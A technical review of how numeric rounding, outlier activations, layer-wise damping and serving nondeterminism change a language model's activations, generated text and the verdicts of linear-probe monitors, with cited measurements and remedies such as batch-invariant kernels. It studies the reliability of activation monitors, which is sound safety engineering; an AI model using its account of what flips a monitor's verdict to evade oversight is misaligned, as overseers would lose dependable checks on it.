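Very large channels probably make Gemma-3-4B look more stable than it is in Khatri's data. When the batch size changed in bf16, Gemma's median relative error was less than half that of Llama-3.1-8B, but its typical coordinate moved by four bf16 steps, compared with three in Llama. The large channels add a great deal to the length of Gemma's activation vector, which lowers the relative error. Khatri didn't test this explanation.

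The choice of measure also changes how fast errors seem to grow with depth. Khatri's relative error rose by a median factor of 1.5 from block 3 to the last block. A measure that compares the activations of many texts at once, after rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible, rose by a factor of 2.1. Khatri attributes the extra growth to a few large channels. Linear CKA, which also compares many texts at once, likewise gives the most weight to the channels that vary most between texts.

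For a linear probe, the relevant quantity is w · δ, the change in the probe's score. It weights each channel as the probe does, so a developer can avoid these problems by comparing w · δ with the score's usual distance from the threshold.

### Standardizing, skipping sinks and reading after normalization

A developer can reduce the influence of large channels by standardizing each channel, which means subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A channel that stays between 295 and 305 then counts about as much as any other, but its rounding error remains larger than an ordinary channel's. A bf16 value near 300 can be off by 1, which becomes an error of 0.2 after standardizing if the channel's standard deviation is 5. An ordinary channel with values near 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has an error of at most 0.004.

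When the training data include sink tokens, massive activations also inflate a channel's standard deviation. If one token in a hundred has the value 10,000 in some channel and the rest are near 1, the standard deviation is about 1,000, and standardizing shrinks the ordinary variation in that channel to almost nothing.

Khatri standardized the inputs of every probe and trained none on raw activations, so those experiments can't show whether standardizing made the probes more stable. A linear probe on standardized inputs is still a linear function of the raw activations, so standardizing changes the weights learned in training but gives no further protection once the probe is in use.

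Leaving out sink tokens removes most massive activations and has almost no downside. It matters most for methods that average over tokens, including the usual way of making a steering vector. Suppose the texts that show a trait each have 50 tokens, the texts that lack it each have 100, and every text has one massive activation of 17,664 in the same channel. The averages in that channel are about 353 and 177, so the steering vector gets a component of about 177 that reflects only the difference in text length. If the other 4,095 coordinates differ by 0.1 each, their combined norm is only 6.4.

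Skipping sinks doesn't help with outlier channels. A monitor that uses only the last token of the prompt can't skip sinks, even though that token may be one if the prompt ends with a period or line break. The arithmetic gives a good reason to skip sinks when averaging, but it doesn't show how many of a probe's classifications would become more stable.

Normalization divides every coordinate by the same number, which leaves relative error and cosine similarity unchanged. Any benefit from reading after normalization must therefore come from the learned constants that follow the division, so the probe should take its input after those have been applied. In the models that Qiu and colleagues examined, the constants greatly reduce the outlier channels. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that the outlier channels were still larger than average in the normalized inputs, and that the next matrices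 damped them. The benefit therefore probably depends on the model. Neither group trained monitors, so their results suggest that reading after normalization is worth trying but don't show that it makes a monitor's verdicts steadier.

### Architectural remedies

Developers of new models can avoid much of this. Qiu and colleagues propose GatedNorm, which multiplies each normalized channel by a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the same vector. The model can then adjust the size of its channels without a huge value in the residual stream. In a 2-billion-parameter model that already had gated attention, GatedNorm lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. In a 24-billion-parameter model, it raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8, and 4-bit quantization then lowered the score by 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 without GatedNorm.

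Removing normalization is riskier, and the evidence is mixed. Sun and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both replaced it with a function that treats each channel separately, and the largest activation fell below 200 in both cases. Sun and colleagues saw no loss of quality, while Qiu and colleagues saw a large one. A likely reason for the difference is the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues' standard rate was about 14 times higher, and their altered model didn't train at all at that rate.

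Gates on attention weaken massive activations but do not always remove them. Qwen3.5 has such gates, and Chen and colleagues found that its maximum activation values were among the smallest of any model family they measured. Su and colleagues still found the usual peaks before its full attention layers.

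## How later layers damp or pass on small disturbances

Khatri's growth rate of about 1% per block combines error carried over from earlier blocks with new error, and comparing ordinary runs can't separate the two. Researchers can track the carried-over error more clearly by perturbing a single activation and measuring how the perturbation changes through the remaining blocks.

### Stable regions and activation plateaus

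Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated the last token's vector near the start of GPT-2 small toward random directions, keeping its length fixed. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial vector with the same average and spread as real ones, the output changed right away. A real activation therefore sits on an activation plateau, a region where moving it hardly affects the output. The plateau is wide, since a 40-degree rotation moves the tip of a vector by 68% of its length.

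Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, explored these areas in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and saved the last token's vector after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. Then they ran the first prompt again with that vector replaced by

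A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the last layer's output moved.

Trained models gave a curve that was flat near A, jumped somewhere in the middle and was flat again near B. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, which means they responded nearly in proportion to t. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Replacing the vector after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

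The regions seem to follow meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, a sharp border separates a prompt about a house that ends in "was very" from the same prompt ending in "was in", but no border separates "a cloud of mist" from "a cloud of dust". The two house prompts need different next words. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Feature-specific error correction

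One theory explains plateaus through superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its residual stream has coordinates. Each concept has its own direction, called a feature. With more features than coordinates, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so every active feature leaks slightly into others. To compute reliably, the model would have to suppress this leakage while letting real features through.

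Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. At layer 2, they rotated the last token's vector a by an angle θ toward a direction d:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a, so the rotation doesn't change the activation's length. They measured the response as the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed streams at the second-to-last layer, and took the median over 30 short web texts. They counted the plateau as broken at the angle where this distance passed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction.

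They then rotated toward mixtures of two directions. Suppose the directions break the plateau at angles θ₁ and θ₂ on their own, and a mixture with shares cos φ and sin φ breaks it at θ. They fitted the exponent p in

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the model isn't specially sensitive to either direction. If p is larger, a disturbance along a mixture of the two must be larger than one along either direction alone to have the same effect. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, sin θ must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large.

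The comparison covered six types of direction. Contrastive directions come from the usual method for making steering vectors, which subtracts average activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Sparse autoencoder directions come from separate networks that break activations into a few active features. MELBO directions come from a search for the directions that change later layers most. The controls were random directions, the main directions of variation in the data (PCA), and average differences between randomly paired activations.

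| Type of direction | Average p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The last column, calculated from the formula, shows that the effect is consistent but modest. Random directions and feature directions both have a plateau, but pushes along the wealth and gender directions have a larger effect than random pushes of the same size.

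The result for contrastive directions held in five other models from different families, with average exponents between 2.24 and 2.63 across all the variations tested, including disturbances at layers 5, 10 and 20. When the researchers rotated the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily to 2. The true effect may be larger, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the exact features but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

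The random-difference control addresses a problem with an earlier version of this claim. In 2024, Heimersheim reported that directions toward other real activations were unusually sensitive, but lost confidence in the result when later work suggested that the choice of baseline explained much of the difference. The newer test uses a stricter baseline and compares directions with their own mixtures. A high exponent still doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, since preliminary attempts to find features by maximizing p produced directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

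### Injected and displaced activations

Plateau experiments measure the effect of a disturbance near the end of the network, but Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, followed it through the layers in between. They added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned toward 1 over the following layers. The part of the disturbance along the injected direction decayed exponentially.

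The cosine similarity could return to 1 even if the later blocks corrected nothing. If a disturbance of constant length 1 stays at right angles to a stream that grows from length 2 to length 50, the similarity rises from 0.89 to 0.9998. The decay along the injected direction is better evidence of damping, because it is an absolute length that doesn't depend on the stream's growth. But it covers only one direction, so the blocks may have rotated the disturbance rather than shrunk it.

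Hahami and colleagues also asked the model which of ten sentences contained the injected vector. Accuracy was 88% for injections at layer 2 and 65% at layer 4, but no better than the 10% expected by chance from layer 11 onward. They attribute the drop partly to damping, but this doesn't fit well, since a vector added at layer 20 passes through fewer damping layers than one added at layer 2. Their other explanation, that a late injection leaves the model too few layers to work out the answer, is more convincing, because in a simpler version with five sentences the correct answer emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20.

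Their vectors also had fixed lengths, which made late injections smaller relative to the stream. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by scaling each vector to four times the typical length of the activations at its layer. Depth still mattered when the relative size stayed the same. OLMo 3 32B picked the right sentence out of nine in 89.6% of trials for injections at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6.

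Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, replaced the whole vector instead of adding to it. They reduced the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to its two main directions of variation and chose a grid of points in that plane. For each point, they replaced the stream at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with the matching activation. The stream tended to return toward its usual path after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after replacements at layer 0. Replacements at layer 31 gave even larger deviations.

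This is weak evidence of correction. The replacement erases everything about the text that lies outside the plane, and the comparison uses a single prompt. Layer 31 is the model's last, so almost no computation remains to bring the stream back. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

### Normalization, saturation or learned correction

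Several mechanisms could produce this damping. Normalization makes a fixed disturbance matter less as the residual stream grows in magnitude. Saturating nonlinearities can shrink the effect of a small change, as when softmax already gives one token nearly all the weight. Later blocks may also have learned to cancel part of what earlier blocks added.

Growth of the residual stream can greatly reduce a disturbance's relative size. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 2-billion-parameter model the length of the stream rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 10 would fall from 13% of the stream's length to 5% even if no block acted on it. But growth shrinks small and large disturbances in the same proportion, so it can't explain a plateau followed by a sudden jump. Plateaus also survive almost unchanged in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm.

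Saturation can explain the flat area and the jump. Holding the MLP outputs constant in GPT-2 Large removes the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant barely affects them, which suggests that the plateaus come from the MLPs. But networks with random weights contain the same nonlinear functions and show no plateaus, so the functions alone aren't enough. Training also has to arrange the weights so that real activations land in the flat areas.

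*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found direct cancellation between neighboring layers in five of seven model families. The updates that neighboring layers add to the stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed the previous layer's update. Updates from layers farther apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. OLMo 7B learned it during training, since it was absent 5% of the way through and had appeared by 21%.

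To test for cause and effect, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's update in Llama 3.1 8B to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition to the update grew nearly linearly with its size.

They also examined the Jacobian, the matrix J in the error recursion. Along the strongest directions of the previous layer's update, its eigenvalues (computed from the symmetric part of J) clustered near −1 and near 0.5. Since a block multiplies an incoming error by I + J, an eigenvalue of −1 removes the error's component along that direction, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 enlarges it by half. Where neighboring layers didn't oppose each other, the eigenvalues clustered near zero. Normalization alone can't explain this selectivity, because it would shrink all directions at right angles to the stream equally.

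The Jacobian describes the response to very small changes, so this result applies most directly to rounding error. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so a random error may shrink along its own direction. But the count doesn't show by how much, and these eigenvalues don't capture anything the block adds in other directions.

Plateaus and cancellation between neighbors are probably separate phenomena. GPT-2 has clear plateaus, but it is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no such cancellation.

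### Rounding error is much smaller than these disturbances

Most of these experiments use disturbances far larger than rounding error. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) gives sizes for comparison, including those of its own moderate steering pushes and of a much larger push from earlier work.

| Disturbance | Size relative to the residual stream |
|---|---|
| Change of batch size in bf16 (median, Khatri) | 0.5–1.3% |
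| Steering in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* | up to 13% |
| 40-degree rotation (Heimersheim and Mendel) | 68% |
| Injection in OLMo 3 (Rubin and colleagues) | 400% |
| Large steering vector from earlier work | nearly 1,000% |

If the output tolerates a push of 68% at an early layer, it should usually tolerate one of 1%, though a small push could still move an activation across a border it was already close to. Rounding also differs from a single early push because every block adds more error, and few layers remain to damp the errors from the last blocks.

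The activations a monitor reads can also change when the output doesn't. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe on layer 24 to identify which sentence had received a vector at layer 0. Early in OLMo's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1%. The disturbance was still detectable after 24 layers in both cases, though it was huge to begin with.

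*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) studies another small disturbance, typing errors in a prompt. It compares the layers whose activations change most with the layers where restoring the original activation recovers the answer. In the two models with the clearest results, restoration tended to help least at the layers that changed most. A developer therefore can't infer a layer's stability from how little the final answer changes.

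Feature-specific correction may help a probe less than it helps the output. Probes detect directions that represent concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the model's response to a direction, relative to its response to mixtures of such directions, was strongest for contrastive directions of this kind. Noise along such a direction could therefore survive better than noise along other directions, though only a small part of a random error lies along any one direction.

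### Consequences for steering strength

The damping that helps against noise also hinders steering. If the steered activation stays within a plateau, the output may hardly change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's sample completions for Gemma-2-9B used rotations of 20 to 30 degrees at layer 2, which move the activation by 35% to 52% of its length.

*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) describes a similar threshold. When researchers steered models toward a longer time horizon, the response followed an S-shaped curve: it barely changed at low steering strength, then rose rapidly and leveled off. In the Qwen family, larger models had steeper curves but roughly the same threshold, which fits the sharper borders that Janiak and colleagues found in larger models. A small increase in strength near the threshold can therefore change behavior far more than doubling a weak vector.

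Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation by the next layer helps explain why steering has sometimes required values up to ten times a feature's natural maximum. In their experiments, the next layer began to correct less effectively once they amplified the previous update beyond twice its normal size. They propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel, but haven't tested this.

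Even small steering vectors can do harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest push that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within 5 points was 1% of the stream's length, according to *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. A bf16 rounding difference is about the same size, but it scatters over thousands of directions, while a steering vector pushes in the same chosen direction each time.

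There is also good evidence that steering vectors can persist. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and tracked the shifts they caused in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer later, the shifts for individual tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their average. The similarity then declined but never fell below 0.3, and it rose again in the late layers. The shifts drifted but kept a common direction, though they may have shrunk, since cosine similarity doesn't measure length.

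*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests persistence by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the steering effect unless the subtraction came late, at about blocks 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. The simplest explanation is that the model's computation keeps depending on the added vector for most of its depth. The test isn't conclusive, because if the blocks had already cancelled the vector, subtracting it would push the residual stream the opposite way and could hide a remaining effect.

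Steering at a late layer can also be weak for reasons other than damping. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) finds that vectors near the output improved task performance less than earlier ones, even though they shifted the next layer's average activation more. Late vectors can still have a large effect when they act on the token the model is about to produce. Sinii and colleagues report that a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and the fully trained one, largely by making "To" more likely as the first word.

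*CircuitSteer* (2026) counters damping by adding vectors at several successive layers, so the stream is less likely to return to its original path. A simpler first step is to scale the steering strength to the length of the stream at the chosen layer, although the same relative strength can have different effects. In the 2-billion-parameter model in *Look Before You Steer*, strengths scaled this way made the text incoherent at layer 24.

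An operator can trace a particular vector by processing the same text with and without it and comparing the streams after every later block. If the difference keeps its length but makes up a smaller share of the stream, the stream has grown. If the difference's component along the added direction shrinks, the blocks are cancelling or rotating it. Cancelling also reduces the total length of the difference, while rotation leaves it unchanged.

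## How rounding changes the generated text

After the last block, rounding error has slightly changed every activation and every score the model computes for a possible next token. With greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, most errors have no effect at this step because the same token still scores highest. Occasionally an error changes which token scores highest, and the two runs then continue with different text.

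### Near-ties

Suppose the leading token has the score z₁ and a rival has z₂, and that a change of serving configuration shifts these scores by d₁ and d₂. The rival overtakes the leader if

d₂ − d₁ > z₁ − z₂

Du and colleagues show that, leaving exact ties aside, rounding changes the chosen token if and only if it raises at least one rival's score, relative to the chosen token's, by more than the gap between them. If the scores are 20.30 and 20.27, raising both by 0.2 changes nothing, but lowering the first by 0.02 and raising the second by 0.02 reverses their order. Shifts this small can't move a rival with a score of 15 into first place. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching between bf16 and fp16 typically moved a score by about 0.026.

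The format the server stores the scores in can also create ties. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so 20.30 and 20.27 both become 20.25. The software then has to break the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token with the lower vocabulary index. In fp16 the spacing is about 0.016, so the two scores stay distinct and in the right order.

Yuan and colleagues report a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one bf16 run. In another run with the same text up to that point, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "know" led by 0.125 in the first run, which is exactly one bf16 step. Measured against the third candidate, "need", the score of "have" was the same in both runs and the score of "know" was one step lower in the second,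 so a single rounding step at the output was enough to change the word.

Exact ties between the top two scores are common in bf16. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama on 100 school math problems in bf16 and fp16, and the two formats produced different texts on 59. In 30 of those, the top two bf16 scores were exactly equal at the step they examined. In the problems where the texts agreed, the median gap between the top two scores was 5.9. The error in the activations was about the same size in both groups, so its size didn't predict which texts would differ.

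### One changed token

The server feeds each chosen token back in as the next input. If the two runs choose different tokens, the first block receives different embeddings at the next step, and the model stores different keys and values, which every later token attends to. From then on the two runs are processing different texts, and the differences between their activations are no longer harmless.

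The chance that two runs diverge grows with the length of the answer. Suppose 1% of steps end in a tie and half of the ties go the other way in the second run. An answer of 256 tokens then has a 72% chance of diverging, and one of 2,000 tokens is almost certain to. These assumptions are close to what Du and colleagues found. Between 0.7% and 1.4% of steps had a gap below 0.001, and 59% to 70% of TinyLlama's answers, which were limited to 256 tokens, diverged. Across all models and tasks, the share ranged from 49% to 100%. Outside the Qwen family, the median first difference came after 34 to 50 tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, every answer differed starting at the first token.

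Reasoning models are more vulnerable to rounding errors because they write long chains of thought and often have several plausible ways to continue. Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) ran four models under 12 serving configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In bf16, over 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to a set of 500 math problems diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

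Their best-known result comes from the same model on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam. The abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in response length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the full spread is wider. If 12 scores have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17.5 points, which is at least six problems on this exam. The standard deviation of response length for a given problem averaged 9,190 tokens.

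The exam's small size makes the accuracy figure look dramatic, since each problem counts for 3.3 points. On the set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. On AIME, fp16 wasn't reliably steadier than bf16. It lowered the standard deviation to 5.74 points for this model but raised it from 4.6 to 6 for a distilled Llama model. In fp32, the standard deviation was zero for both. The two models that don't write long chains of thought varied by less than 2 points in bf16, although Yuan and colleagues capped those models' answers at 2,048 tokens and gave the reasoning models up to 32,768.

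Even when rounding changes the generated text, the result is often the same. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B produced the same token sequence in bf16 and fp16 on only 26% of programming problems, yet its two programs both passed or both failed on 98%. Correctness changed more often in math. On 100 math problems, the same model was right only in bf16 on 9 and only in fp16 on 10. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, at 27% and 28%, so a benchmark average can hide changes in individual answers.

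### The flipping threshold

Zhu and colleagues measured how large the final error must be to change an answer. In runs where they shortened every kernel's output, they recorded the mean squared error in the normalized vector that enters the output matrix. They also counted how often a model's final choice on 200 medical exam questions differed from its choice in fp32. They describe a threshold above which the share of changed answers rises sharply. Below it, the error is too small to overcome the gap between the top two candidates.

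Their larger test, on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, suggests a more gradual rise. The square root of the squared error gives a typical error per coordinate, which for Qwen3-14B compares with the changed answers as follows:

| Arithmetic | Typical error per coordinate | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.036 | 8.03% |
| fp16 | 0.0051 | 3.84% |
| TF32 | 0.0035 | 2.11% |
| HEAL, residual stream only | 0.0026 | 1.36% |
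| HEAL, residual stream and attention | 0.0012 | 0.92% |
| HEAL, complete | 0.00011 | 0.07% |
| fp32 | 0.000013 | 0.01% |

For errors up to the size of fp16's, the share of changed answers is roughly proportional to the error. Near-ties between candidate tokens would produce this pattern, because halving the error roughly halves the number of near-ties it can reverse. The share rises more slowly between fp16 and bf16, probably because most long answers already contain a changed token at fp16. Plotting the error on a logarithmic scale can make a proportional relationship look like a sudden surge.

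So each question has its own threshold, and the thresholds vary widely. Some answers change under almost any error. Zhu and colleagues found that many of the answers that still changed at high precision came from questions on which the model wavered between options, sometimes looping without ever reaching an answer. An operator can choose an error level at which changed answers are rare, but no level in these data eliminates them.

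### Identical bits or smaller errors

An operator can make a model's text reproducible either by fixing the order of every addition, so that two runs match to the last bit, or by making the errors so small that they rarely reverse a near-tie. The table compares methods of both kinds. Its times come from different workloads, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | What stays the same | Time relative to normal 16-bit serving |
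|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang (LMSYS) | Every bit, for any batch, on one hardware and software setup | 1.2–1.6 times |
| fp32 arithmetic (Zhu and colleagues) | More than 99.9% of answers, across three GPU types | 4.2–13.1 times |
| HEAL, complete (Zhu and colleagues) | More than 99.9% of answers, across three GPU types | 1.7–2.2 times |
| HEAL, residual stream only (Zhu and colleagues) | About 98% of answers, across three GPU types | 1.0–1.2 times |
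| fp32 output scores at near-ties (Du and colleagues) | 55–63% of TinyLlama's texts, between bf16 and fp16 | under 1.04 times, at small batch sizes |

Identical bits are a stronger guarantee than identical text. The activations also match, so a probe gives exactly the same score, and an auditor can check the match with a simple comparison. Identical bits don't make the results more accurate, since a batch-invariant bf16 kernel still rounds to bf16. With such kernels, the guarantee doesn't extend to other types of GPU, and Thinking Machines caution that a new version of PyTorch may also change the values. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that extends the guarantee across GPU architectures by restricting all arithmetic to one standardized multiply-and-add operation.

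Reducing rounding errors works across different machines more easily, but it doesn't prevent every change in the output. At HEAL's average rate of 0.07%, about 700 final answers in a million would still change on questions like those in the test, and the wording could change more often.

Estimates of how much extra time and memory fp32 needs vary widely. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice the time and memory of bf16. Their own method, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts each one to fp32 just before using it, which saves 34% of the memory that full fp32 would need. Zhu and colleagues used LayerCast for their fp32 runs and found that each token took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long as in bf16. Du and colleagues found only 38% more latency when they ran all of a model's arithmetic in fp32. The workload probably explains much of the difference. Du and colleagues processed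 single requests, where loading weights from memory takes up much of the time. Zhu and colleagues sent 1,024 requests at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, and an H100 does bf16 matrix arithmetic 14.8 times as fast as fp32.

HEAL avoids most of that overhead by splitting numbers in two. For example, fp16 can't represent 1.0003, because the next fp16 number above 1 is about 1.001. HEAL stores 1 in one fp16 number and the remainder, multiplied by 1,024, in another. It then uses the fast 16-bit units to multiply both by the weights, and adds the results in fp32. For queries, keys and values, it uses 16-bit integers with a shared scale, which take up about as much memory as bf16 but usually have finer steps.

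The version of HEAL with the least overhead may be the most useful for monitoring. It keeps the residual stream in fp32, uses fp16 instead of bf16 inputs for matrix multiplications, and leaves attention in fp16. For Qwen3-14B, this made the final error about 14 times smaller than in bf16. Probes in earlier layers should also benefit, because the sums in the stream are no longer rounded to 16 bits, but Zhu and colleagues report the error only at the end of the network.

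Du and colleagues propose a repair that works only at the output. When the top two scores are less than 0.001 apart, the server recomputes them in fp32 from the same final activation. Two different bf16 scores above 0.25 always differ by more than that, so almost only exact ties trigger the rule in bf16. On the school math problems, it acted in 30 of the 59 diverging cases and fixed 22 of those 30. In the other 29, the activations had already drifted too far apart for more precise scores to help. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above, which rules out the repair for most busy servers. The repair also leaves the activations unchanged, so it can stabilize the text but not a probe's input.

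Adding precision in the wrong place can reduce agreement. When Du and colleagues recomputed the scores in fp32 only at near-ties, agreement on the math problems was 63%. It was 60% when they recomputed the scores at every step, and 44% when they extended fp32 into the last layers of the model. A partial correction changes the scores at steps where the two formats already agreed, which can create new differences.

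### Current support in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving engines, both offer batch-invariant modes. The current manual page, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature beta. It covers Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onward, several AMD Instinct GPUs and Intel's GPUs, whereas an earlier version required an Nvidia H100 or newer. The list of tested models includes Llama 3, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and several DeepSeek models. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM adds their partial totals in a fixed order, which makes results repeatable only for a given number of GPUs.

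SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that works with most of the engine's usual features, except that operators can't reuse the stored beginnings of prompts with FlashInfer, one of the three most common attention kernels. When SGLang introduced the mode in September 2025, LMSYS sent sets of prompts 50 times in varying batches. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while in deterministic mode each prompt produced the same output every time. The slowdown averaged 34% with the two faster attention kernels. At the time, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

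Neither manual page gives a current figure for the slowdown, so the best evidence comes from researchers who built alternatives and had an interest in making the existing modes look bad. In *BlockLock* (2026), vLLM's mode more than doubled latency on two Qwen3 models with four requests per batch. The slowdown occurs partly because both engines use one conservative kernel for each operation instead of the fastest one for the current batch, as *Detent* (2026) points out. It can also affect users who don't need reproducibility. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required it forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

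A faster approach keeps the normal kernels but always gives them a batch of the same shape, padded with dummy entries when there are too few requests. The kernels then add numbers in the same order each time. BlockLock fixes the batch shape and adds 5% to 7% to vLLM's normal latency. *CoRun* (2026), which relies on padding, reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. The method requires kernels that give a request the same result at every position in the batch, so operators need to test for this first.

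Batch invariance also doesn't cover everything a server varies. SGLang's developers changed how it cuts long prompts into chunks, because the normal cutting points depend on other users' requests. *Vosti* (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM while varying the batch size, the chunk size, the reuse of stored prompts, and whether the model read a text as a prompt or generated it token by token. Both engines still produced mismatched scores. Vosti's own system removes these differences and generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's mode, but more slowly than SGLang's.

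### What a monitor reads after the text diverges

This effect doesn't change the input to a monitor that reads only the user's prompt, because the prompt is the same in every run. A monitor that reads the model's answer may receive different words. For example, the 500th generated token may be part of a calculation check in one run and part of the conclusion in another. If a probe's scores differ between the runs, the different text may be the cause, and both scores may be correct. Khatri's counts of changed tokens and changed verdicts at generated positions therefore need to be read together.

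A developer can isolate the effect of rounding by recording the tokens from one run and feeding them to the model under the other configuration, as Zhu and colleagues did to measure hidden error. The same method helps when auditing a conversation that a monitor flagged. Sending the prompt again may produce a different answer with nothing in it to flag, so the auditor can run the stored answer through the model to give the monitor the same text. The activations may still differ slightly, even in a batch-invariant mode, because the server now processes the answer as part of the prompt instead of generating it.

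Divergence also complicates tests of steering vectors. Suppose a developer runs a 30-problem exam once with a vector and once without it, and accuracy changes by 5 points. In the AIME results, changing only the hardware and batch size produced larger differences. The developer would need more problems or several runs before attributing the change to the vector.

In ordinary use, rounding adds only a little to the variety that random sampling already produces. Most chat services sample at a temperature above zero, so the server draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, and the same prompt can produce many answers even with perfect arithmetic. A monitor for such a service has to work on all of these answers, and a developer can test this by sampling several for each prompt.

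Even with a fixed random seed, rounding errors can change which token is chosen. According to LMSYS, SGLang adds seeded random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This noise is identical in every run with the same seed, so a rounding error changes the token only when the two highest totals are nearly equal.

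## How often rounding changes a probe's verdict

Near-ties between tokens are common because a language model chooses from 100,000 or more candidates. A probe usually has only two possible answers, so fewer of its decisions are close. How often rounding flips its verdicts depends on how many texts score near the decision boundary and how far rounding moves those scores.

### The condition for a flip

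As explained earlier, a linear probe's verdict flips when a change δ in the activation carries its score, w · x + b, across zero. This score is also called the margin. For a flip, w · δ must have the opposite sign to the margin and be larger:

|w · δ| > |w · x + b|

An activation vector with 4,096 coordinates, a length of 100 and a relative error of 1% has an error δ of length 1. If w also has length 1, the size of the margin equals the distance from the boundary. An error pointing straight at the boundary would then flip the verdict on any text less than 1 away from it. If the error is instead spread evenly over all directions, it changes the margin by an amount with a standard deviation of about 1/64, or 0.016, so the verdict on a text 0.05 from the boundary has less than a 0.1% chance of flipping.

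The overall flip rate is roughly the average size of w · δ, here 0.0125, times the density of texts at the boundary, so halving the noise halves the flip rate. If one text in ten lies within 0.5 of the boundary on either side, the density is 10% per unit of distance, and about 0.12% of verdicts flip.

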